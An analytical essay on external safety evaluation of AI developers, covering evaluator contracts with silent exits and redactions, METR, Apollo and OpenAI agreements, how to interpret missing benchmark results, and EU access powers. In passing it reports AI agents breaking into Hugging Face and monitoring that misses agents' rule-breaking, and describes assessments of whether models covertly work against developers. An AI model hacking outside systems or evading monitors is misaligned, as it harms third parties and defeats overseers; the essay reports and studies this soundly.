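The second entry uses the Future of Life Institute's real dates, so the institute could have written it for xAI with the information it already had. It is better than "failed to submit" because it reports what happened without implying a motive. If xAI had replied that it declined, the institute could have used the wording of the first entry.

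When a developer gives evaluators partial access, a comparison needs to record more than a "yes" for external testing. For its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded how long OpenAI had given external evaluators before release and what kinds of access they had. The longest continuous access was more than two weeks but no more than three, which is at most 15 business days. The lowest access level proposed by Charnock and colleagues requires at least 20 business days. The entry also lists access to versions of the model with the filters off and without safety training. A "yes" alone would have hidden both the short time and the relatively deep access.

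There is a reasonable case for scoring non-participation as well as recording it. If skipping the survey didn't lower a company's grade, a company with embarrassing answers would do best to skip it, and OpenAI's admission about incident reporting would have been a mistake. The Future of Life Institute rightly counts the survey under information sharing, but the overall grade then combines how safely a company behaves with how willing it is to answer the survey. Publishing a second grade without the survey indicator would solve this, and would also show whether Z.ai still ranks above Alibaba Cloud.

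Evaluators can't always explain a gap. Some don't know the reason because the developer never replied. Others may have promised not to reveal it, as with METR's silent exit. An evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model also has a motive to leave the entry blank rather than write "declined". Publishing the same few facts about every company, including those that took part, would make a "declined" entry look less like an accusation.

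## Agreements that let developers withdraw or control publication

Whether an evaluator can explain a gap in its report depends largely on its contract with the developer. Suppose an evaluator working inside an AI company finds that the company's monitoring software misses half of its AI agents' attempts to break the rules. Several terms of the contract affect whether the public hears about it:

- If the company has an exit right, it can withdraw before publication. If the exit is silent, nobody learns that it took part.
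- If the company can redact the report, it can remove the figure or the evidence behind it. The evaluator may not be free to mention the gap.
- If the company reviews the report first, it may be able to correct mistakes only, or to block the whole text.
- If the company chooses which evaluators come in and which employees they can question, they may never meet the engineer who knew about the problem.
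- If the company restricts whom the evaluator can work for next, the evaluator may be unable to check whether a rival's monitoring is any better.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, describes the process:

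1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information, such as how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it approved some of that information for the public report, it could leave silently, for any reason.
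4. METR wrote a public report covering all four companies.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. They could comment, and METR made minor corrections and additions, but they had no right to approve or block the text.

Companies could still withdraw silently when METR wrote the private reports, so a company could have learned what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. By the time a company received the courtesy draft, it could point out errors but could no longer withdraw silently.

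METR assessed companies, not particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. That makes a withdrawal even harder to notice, because outsiders have no product launch at which to expect a result.

### Why four names don't rule out a fifth

The published list of four participants would be the same whether only four companies joined and all of them finished, or a fifth also joined, gave METR its models, read its private report and then left.

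METR made clear that any company could have withdrawn partway through, but it had promised not to reveal whether one did. If METR announced after each exercise that nobody had left, readers would know that a company had withdrawn the first time it made no such announcement. An evaluator that promises to keep withdrawals confidential therefore has to say nothing whether or not a company leaves, so its silence is not evidence that one did.

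A leak is also unlikely, because few people even within METR would know. METR's (2026) post on how it protects confidential information describes six levels of confidentiality. For non-public models, the developer's identity is in the most restricted level. Only the researchers directly involved know it, and they use code names.

By December 2026, METR's home page named Amazon as a fifth company that had helped to pilot its risk assessments. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October, which Amazon may have joined. METR would also be unlikely to advertise a partnership with a company that had used a silent exit, so the home page gives no reason to think that Amazon left the first exercise.

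### The redaction summary statement

Companies that stayed in the pilot could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. To help readers judge the effect of redactions, METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report. METR wrote there that, apart from what the report explicitly noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

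METR's statement is useful because METR had seen the missing material and vouched that its conclusions did not depend on it. If a company had removed something important, METR would have qualified the statement or added a note to the text.

But METR decided what counted as important, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims, and these removals didn't affect the statement. Readers can't tell how many details are missing or which company removed them. They may also care about different things from METR. A regulator might want to know how often one company's agents misbehaved, even if METR's conclusions about the industry would be the same without that figure.

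### What METR held back, and why

METR admitted that its interest in staying on good terms with AI companies had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. This interest also affected smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

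The unflattering claims may be the least serious of these. METR says it dropped them when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and a careful author would often do the same. But if it held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, the report would slightly favour the companies.

Avoiding comparisons probably hurt readers more, because a customer or lawmaker would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls. That company benefits most if readers can't easily tell from the report.

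METR had reasons to accept these terms. There was no established template for such an exercise, and the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. Some previous contracts had required METR to submit its reports for approval. METR stood by its conclusions, but said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

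The better terms did not immediately become the norm. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

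METR also defended this arrangement. It argued that developers should be able to share technical details with an evaluator in confidence, and that both sides could develop better methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR remained free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company.

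Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The two sides discussed ways to keep embedded evaluators from taking trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban covered whole organisations, a group such as METR could not study two companies at once. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban that broad seems unlikely to be in force, but the companies may still restrict individual researchers.

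Both companies disputed parts of this account in their replies to Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This confirms part of what the anonymous sources had said. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

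A company may be able to weaken a finding by classifying the key evidence as confidential, even without a veto over the whole report. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

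Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It can still redact narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publicly say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

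Those terms don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish, so Amodei's promise currently describes METR's position but not SecureBio's. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

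A week later, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published the results of a summer review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had given OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The review ended in August, before OpenAI promised editorial independence, so these terms did not break that promise, but they were a recent exception to the practice OpenAI described to Reuters as standard.

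### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four research organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
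| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Not given | After redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not given | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

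Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Each report will also list the questions that Apollo could not answer.

A separate rule covers conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo can publish this only after establishing it independently, for instance from the logs, or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The public can then learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something, even if the engineer's information stays secret. METR's silent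 exit would have prevented that disclosure.

OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo sees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported that Apollo considers its freedom to describe these limits an essential part of the agreement.

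METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment that would include a developer's internal incidents, such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI instead agreed to an assessment of one training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope. METR had published its proposal in October, so anyone can compare it with what OpenAI agreed to.

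### "Employee-like access"

Most of the criticism concerned Sam Altman's 12 September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with that employee.

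Control over interviews may matter as much as control over the final text, because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. An evaluator can report that OpenAI withheld a document it asked for, but it can't report that a problem was left out if nobody mentioned the problem.

Mother Jones added that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the argument about control fits the terms that Apollo disclosed.

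Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access and are not hired for one specific job. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's stated reasons for the firings involved sharing information with outside safety researchers, which could make other employees reluctant to speak even in approved interviews. He added that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

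OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, as ITPro reported. That commitment is looser than Altman's promise, and OpenAI could keep it without giving anyone employee-level access.

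### The price of a silent exit

The best argument for a silent exit is that it may persuade cautious companies to take part. A company entering an untested process can't know what the evaluator will find or how fairly it will describe the findings, and an exit limits that risk. METR's pilot brought in four of the largest developers and gave the public an assessment of AI use that people outside could not otherwise see. But METR offered the exit to all participants, so the pilot can't show which of them would have refused without it.

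The harm from withdrawals depends on why companies leave. If they leave because the work takes too much staff time, the public loses some information but doesn't get a distorted picture. If they leave because of what the evaluator found, the published results omit the companies that did worst. For example, if six companies join and the evaluator finds serious failures at two, which then withdraw, the final report could truthfully state that no participating company had a serious failure. A reader who took this to describe the industry would be wrong about a third of the companies examined, and the evaluator could not correct the mistake.

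METR's choice was defensible for a first pilot, especially because it told readers about the withdrawal. It is harder to defend in later rounds, when companies know what the process involves. Anthropic and OpenAI have since publicly named their embedded evaluators before the work was finished. They did so after the Hugging Face attack and under political pressure, so companies that face less scrutiny might still insist on secrecy.

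An evaluator could keep some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by letting companies withdraw secretly only until it delivers the private report. Companies could still leave if the process became too burdensome, but they couldn't do so secretly after seeing their results. The evaluator could also publish the number of companies that started, but there are so few leading developers that this might almost identify the one that left. A company that wanted to be able to withdraw secretly would probably object.

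Announcing the participants at the start would be simpler and would make later withdrawals much easier to notice. Apollo has publicly promised two reports on OpenAI, so if OpenAI ended the arrangement after the first, readers would know to ask about the second.

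## What can be concluded from a missing result

Naming the participants in advance helps readers notice a missing result, but they still have to interpret it. A missing result can change a model's place in a ranking. It may also be evidence about the model, because a developer that expects a bad result has an extra reason to refuse the test.

### Missing at random and not at random

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 50 on programming and 50 on biology. A filter blocks 40 of the biology questions, and the model gets 54 of the other 60 right. That is 90%, but whether it is a fair estimate for the full test depends on why the 40 answers are missing.

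If a server crash had wiped out 40 answers at random, the model would probably have done about as well on those as on the rest, and 90% would be a reasonable estimate of its full score. But the filter blocked only biology questions. Suppose the model got 48 of the 50 programming questions right and 6 of the 10 biology questions that reached it. If it had also got 60% of the 40 blocked questions right, its full score would be 78%.

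The 78% estimate assumes that results are missing at random, meaning that the model would have done as well on the missing questions as on the questions of the same kind that it answered. Some kinds of question can still be more likely to go missing than others. If the gaps are related to the model's performance even within one subject, the results are missing not at random. For example, if the filter mostly caught the hardest biology questions, the model might have got only 16 of the 40 right, for a full score of 70%.

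Charles Manski shows in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) that the available results can never refute the missing-at-random assumption, because only the missing answers could contradict it. Evaluators can still look for indirect evidence, such as whether other models score lower on the blocked questions than on the rest.

### Worst-case bounds

Manski first assumes nothing about the missing results. The model in the example might have failed all 40 blocked questions or passed all of them, so its full score lies between 54% and 94%. In general, if a model answers a share *s* of the questions and gets a share *a* of those right, the lower bound is *a* × *s* and the upper bound is *a* × *s* + (1 − *s*).

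Now suppose a rival model answered every question and scored 80%. To tie, the first model would have needed to answer 26 of the 40 blocked questions correctly, or 65%. The results don't show whether it would have, so the two models can't be ranked.

A longer test with the same share of blocks would not narrow the range. With 1,000 questions and 400 blocks, the range would still be 40 points wide, because its width equals the share of missing answers. Manski treats this problem separately from sampling error, which shrinks as a test gets longer.

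A model whose score must lie between 54% and 94% can still be compared with some rivals. On this test, it is certainly ahead of a rival that scored 50% and behind one that scored 95%. Fewer comparisons are certain if the rival also left questions unanswered. A rival that answered 90% of the questions and got 80% of those right would have a range of 72% to 82%, so the first model could be anywhere from 28 points behind it to 22 points ahead.

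*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018), which examines a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, warns that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative. Assumptions can narrow them, but Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The missing-at-random assumption, which nobody can check, is strong enough to reduce the whole range to a single number.

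Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough to support a conclusion. Suppose a fallback model, older than the one under test, answered the 40 blocked questions and got 28 right. If the newer model would have done at least as well on those questions, its full score is at least 82%, and it beats the rival, which scored 80%. On this assumption, a score that includes fallback answers is a lower bound on what the newer model would score alone. The assumption is plausible if the newer model does better on everything both have answered, though new models are sometimes worse than older ones at particular tasks.

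The same reasoning applies to ranks when a whole developer is missing. A company that ranked third among the 13 that Wan and colleagues scored for transparency could rank anywhere from third to thirteenth among the 23 they contacted.

### Three ways to score a gap

| Treatment of the 40 blocked questions | Published score | Against a rival on 80% | What the score describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
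| Drop them | 90% | Ahead | The model, on the questions that reached it |
| Count them as failures | 54% | Behind | The service that customers get without a fallback |
| Report the range | 54% to 94% | Undetermined | What the model could have scored on the full test |

Leaving blocked questions out of the score rewards a developer for blocking whatever its model does badly. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right scores 70%. If a filter blocked 20 of the 30 it gets wrong, its score would rise to 87.5%, or 70 of 80. A model's average rises in the same way when its developer declines a whole test that the model would have done badly on and the evaluator averages the others.

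Counting blocks as failures removes that reward and is the right choice for a customer who needs answers. But it can badly understate the model's knowledge, as it did in Vals AI's lower score for Claude Fable 5 on graduate science questions.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a zero also makes the model look safer. If a developer declines a hacking test and the evaluator enters a zero, the model appears unable to hack anything. The upper bound on the score matters more for these tests. If a model passed 54 of the 60 hacking tasks it was given, and another 40 were not run, a regulator deciding whether to worry should plan for the possibility that it can do 94 of the 100.

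Reporting the range is the most honest option, but it makes models harder to rank. An evaluator who needs a single ranking could publish the 90% and the 54% side by side, along with the share of questions blocked, so that readers can work out the range themselves.

### How refusals reorder a ranking

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) measures how much the treatment of refusals affects rankings. The researchers adapted nine published tests of model persuasiveness to a common set-up and ran them on the same 15 models. Some tests call for honest arguments, such as making a case on a social issue, while others call for manipulation. In MakeMePay, for instance, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk a simulated person into donating money.

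The published methods have no common rule for refusals. Five of the seven academic studies behind them don't mention refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refused or empty attempts as zero, then repeated the analysis without those attempts.

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the eight methods that gave reliable results, the average correlation was 0.252 when refusals counted as zeros and 0.342 when they were left out. Counting refusals as zeros lowered the agreement by about a quarter. Most of the disagreement remained when refusals were left out, so they were only part of the cause.

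Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, in which a model tries to get someone to say a codeword without noticing. Removing that result accounted for 0.054 of the 0.090 difference. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every attempt. When refusals were scored as zero, Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation.

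Some refusals were harder to spot. In one test, models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. Models refused or corrected the claim in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, and those that did so more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.81). When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%.

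GPT-5.6 Sol's high score doesn't show that it is a better liar than most models. It argued as asked in only about 36% of its paragraphs, and these may have involved the claims that were easiest to defend. The worst-case bounds on its success rate, had it always complied, are about 33% and 97%, and the median is well inside that range. The low original score doesn't show that it lacks the ability, either.

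These were mostly the models' own refusals, but the researchers also counted refusal signals from the provider, so some may have been provider blocks. The arithmetic is the same when a developer refuses a test. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from persuasive success, so that readers can tell what a model can do from what it will do. They also note that developers can measure ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training.

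### Why silence can look like the worst result

Bounds on a missing result don't depend on why it is missing. But developers choose whether to refuse testing, and economists have studied what buyers should conclude when a seller chooses to withhold information.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about the number, but may say nothing. A rational buyer assumes that a box with no label is empty, because a seller with even three apples would benefit from saying so. The buyer likewise takes a label promising "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven.

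Suppose every AI model has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and each developer wants outsiders to think its model's score is high. An external evaluator will measure and publish the score for free if the developer agrees.

If no developer agreed to testing, readers would assume an average score of 50 for every model. Developers whose models would score above 50 would then gain by agreeing. Once they did, the untested models would all be between 0 and 50, and readers would lower their estimate for those to 25. Developers with models between 25 and 50 would then want to take part, which would lower the estimate to 12.5, and so on, in a process economists call unravelling.

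If all developers below some threshold *T* stay silent, their average score is *T*/2. Readers will credit a developer exactly at the threshold with *T* if it takes the test but only *T*/2 if it stays silent, so it takes the test unless *T* is zero. Every developer except the worst therefore has a reason to disclose, and readers are right to treat silence as the worst result.

"Worst" here means the worst score that is still plausible given everything else readers know. If customers' experience already shows that a model would score at least 60, its developer's silence can't reasonably lower the estimate below 60. The developer therefore doesn't fall behind a weaker one that published a score of 30.

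In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion using the example of a salesman who decides which facts about a product to reveal, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact mentioned. A launch announcement with ten benchmark scores can be read the same way. If the developer ran 40 comparable tests and had space for only ten, the other 30 results were probably no better than the worst of the ten, relative to what readers would expect on each test.

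The argument needs strong assumptions. Disclosure must be free and easy to verify, the developer must know its score, and readers must know that it does and notice when the score is missing. Milgrom makes the last assumption explicitly, that the buyer can detect any withholding. A silent exit from an evaluation violates it, because readers can't be suspicious about a missing result if they don't know the result exists.

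In practice, many sellers do keep quiet. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the failure of unravelling as one of the three main theoretical questions in its review.

### When disclosure has a cost

One explanation, which the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia proposed in 1983, is that disclosure costs something. Smith derives the general result in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and it is easy to apply to scores from 0 to 100.

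Suppose that taking part in a test is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, perhaps because of staff time or lost secrets. A developer at the threshold score *T* is indifferent between disclosing, which is worth *T* − 10, and staying silent, which is worth *T*/2, so *T* is 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and readers correctly estimate their average score at 10. A developer with a score of 15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 5 instead of 10. A developer with a score of 60 still discloses because it gets 50 instead of 10.

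A modest cost therefore explains why some developers stay silent, but it does little to excuse them, because they are all in the bottom fifth. Silence becomes harder to interpret as the cost rises. At 40 points, every developer below 80 stays silent, and their average is 40. At 50 points or more, no developer discloses.

This model assumes that the cost is the same for every developer. Smith notes that researchers often criticise that assumption, and it looks doubtful for AI. A leading developer may have more valuable methods to protect than a weak one, so some of the developers with missing results may be among the best.

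### When some developers cannot disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. The model works the same way if some managers have the information but cannot credibly reveal it.

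Suppose half of all developers cannot take the test, for reasons unrelated to how good their models are, and readers can't tell which half. The silent group then includes developers with average models, so silence is less damaging, and more of the developers with weak models that could take the test decide not to.

To find the threshold, set *T* equal to the average score of everyone who is silent. Out of every 100 developers, 50 cannot disclose and have an average score of 50. Another *T*/2 of them could disclose but have scores below *T*, with an average of *T*/2. This gives

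*T* = (50 × 50 + *T*/2 × *T*/2) ÷ (50 + *T*/2),

which simplifies to *T*² + 200*T* = 10,000, so *T* is about 41.4. Readers who see no result should lower their estimate from 50 to about 41, not to zero.

The proportion of developers that cannot disclose makes a large difference:

| Developers that cannot disclose | Average score of the silent developers | Share of the silent developers that could have disclosed |
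| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Readers should be very suspicious of a missing result when almost every developer can take the test, but they can infer almost nothing from one when hardly any can. Even if only a few developers have a good reason for not disclosing a score, some of the others can benefit from staying silent. For example, if only 10% cannot disclose, a developer whose model scored 20 can stay silent and readers will assume a score of 24.

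That protection disappears if outsiders can check the excuse. Readers would then assume a score of 50 for developers that really cannot disclose, and the argument about apples would apply fully to everyone else. Developers with a genuine reason for refusing therefore benefit from documenting it, and vague excuses help those with bad results.

### An experiment on trusting silence

These models assume that readers draw the right conclusions. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests this assumption in a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then decided how to act. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs, which helped separate mistaken expectations from other reasons for a choice.

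Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

Misplaced trust can stop the unravelling. In the earlier example, suppose instead that disclosure is free and every developer can take the test, but a quarter of readers assume that a silent developer is average, with a score of 50. The other readers work out the true average of the silent group, *T*/2. At the threshold, *T* = ¼ × 50 + ¾ × *T*/2, so *T* is 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and readers' average estimate of them is 20, twice the group's true average. This has the same effect on who stays silent as a cost of 10 points. If half the readers made that assumption, the threshold would be about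 33.

Players in a laboratory game may be less careful than a regulator or a company choosing a supplier. However, receivers in the game were told that there was something to disclose, whereas the reader of an AI leaderboard may not notice that a model is absent. Feedback is also rarer in real life, because most missing results stay missing. ARC Prize's delayed tests of Claude Fable 5 are an exception. Anyone who had taken the earlier gap as a sign of weak reasoning would have learned from the model's high scores that they were wrong.

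### Judging a developer's reason for refusing

How suspicious a refusal should make readers depends on how much more often developers refuse when the result would be bad. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If developers of flawed models refuse testing 60% of the time and other developers refuse 30% of the time, a refusal should raise the official's estimate to about 33%. If an order stops both groups from taking part, the missing result should leave the estimate at 20%.

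**Secrecy.** Dye defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could change a company's future earnings. Activations, training data and internal documents fit that definition well, so a refusal to give an evaluator deep access is weak evidence of a bad result. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to refuse a test that only sends prompts to a model already on sale, because competitors can send prompts too and the test would reveal little they couldn't learn themselves.

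Developers may also hide good results because disclosing them could hurt the company. Smith describes economic models in which companies tend to withhold good news that helps their competitors, for example by revealing strong demand for a product they all sell. In one model from 1990, good news makes another party more likely to act in a way that harms the company, and the company discloses only middling results.

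A developer might refuse a test of dangerous abilities because its model is too capable. A high hacking score might impress customers, but it could also lead a government to restrict the model. Readers who assumed that the refusal meant a low score would then believe the opposite of the truth. Before treating a missing result as the worst result, readers have to work out which result the developer would least like to see published.

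A developer's claim that it refused a test because of cost is credible if the test is expensive compared with the value of a good result. Hosting outside staff for months is a burden, especially for a small company. Giving an evaluator a few days of ordinary access before a major launch costs a large developer very little, so by Verrecchia's reasoning a developer with a good result would usually accept. Evaluators can check the claim by offering to pay or to do more of the work themselves. If the developer still refuses, cost was probably not the main reason.

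**Government instruction.** If a binding government instruction keeps every model from being tested, outsiders can learn nothing about a particular model from its missing result. The reported US request to keep new models from AISI comes close to this, so it belongs near the bottom row of the table above. But the request was not binding, so a developer that expected a bad result would have had an extra reason to comply. If a rule applied only to the most capable models, a refusal under it would suggest that the model is powerful, but not that it is unsafe.

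A single missing result is also less worrying from a developer that regularly publishes unflattering results than from one that publishes only successes. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits.

Suspicion is most justified when a developer blocks publication or withdraws after seeing the result, as companies in METR's pilot could. By then the developer knows how its model did and has already spent most of the money and effort the test requires. It may still be protecting secrets, but if it still objects after the evaluator offers to remove the confidential details, the most likely reason is the finding.

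### When the developer does not know the score

Unlike Grossman's seller, who can count the apples, a developer often doesn't know before a test how its model would do. Its own results are an imperfect guide because they can depend heavily on the set-up. For example, OpenAI's run of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 gave a score about five times the official one.

A developer with only a rough idea of how its model would score can still decline tests that it expects to go badly. Its refusal is evidence that it expects a low score, but that expectation may be wrong. If the expectation is little better than a guess, the refusal is very weak evidence about the model.

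A developer that doesn't know how its model would score might even be expected to agree to a test. In the example where half of developers cannot disclose, readers assume a silent developer's model would score about 41, while an untested model would score 50 on average. Taking a free test would therefore raise the score readers assign to the model, on average, even if the evaluator was certain to publish the result. But developers may care more about avoiding a bad result than about getting a good one. If a company would lose its government contracts over a very low score and gain little new business from a very high one, it could sensibly refuse without expecting to do badly.

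Excusing developers that don't know their scores would also give them a reason not to find out. A company could skip an awkward internal test and then truthfully tell outsiders that it had no result to share. An evaluator can make this harder by asking whether and when the developer has run a similar test. If it has, the usual suspicion about withheld results applies. If it hasn't, it has no bad score to hide, but it is releasing a model without knowing whether the model has the dangerous ability or fault the test would look for.

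## Laws that require access for testing

Developers are usually free to refuse a test, which is the main reason outsiders have to guess why they refused. This changed in the European Union on 2 August 2026, when the regulator gained the power to fine a company that won't let it examine a model. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report on outside testing, but neither state requires them to allow it.

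### The EU's power to test a model

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office enforces its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone who broke them. The EU therefore relied on developers to cooperate when it wanted to examine a model. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

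The European Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information. According to its *Article 91*, developers must supply what is requested, and the Commission can fine developers that give incomplete or misleading answers.

If a developer's answers don't show whether it is complying with the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult a board of member states first. A request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.

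Detailed rules on these evaluations came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, source code and access to the computers that host it. The Commission can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Sam Altman promised outside assessors roughly this access in September, but critics say the assessors did not get it.

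The regulation also rules out several partial refusals. A developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, so supplying only a heavily filtered or tightly rate-limited version could count as a failure to give access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. ARC Prize could only ask Anthropic for a similar arrangement, and it did not run the test when Anthropic didn't provide one.

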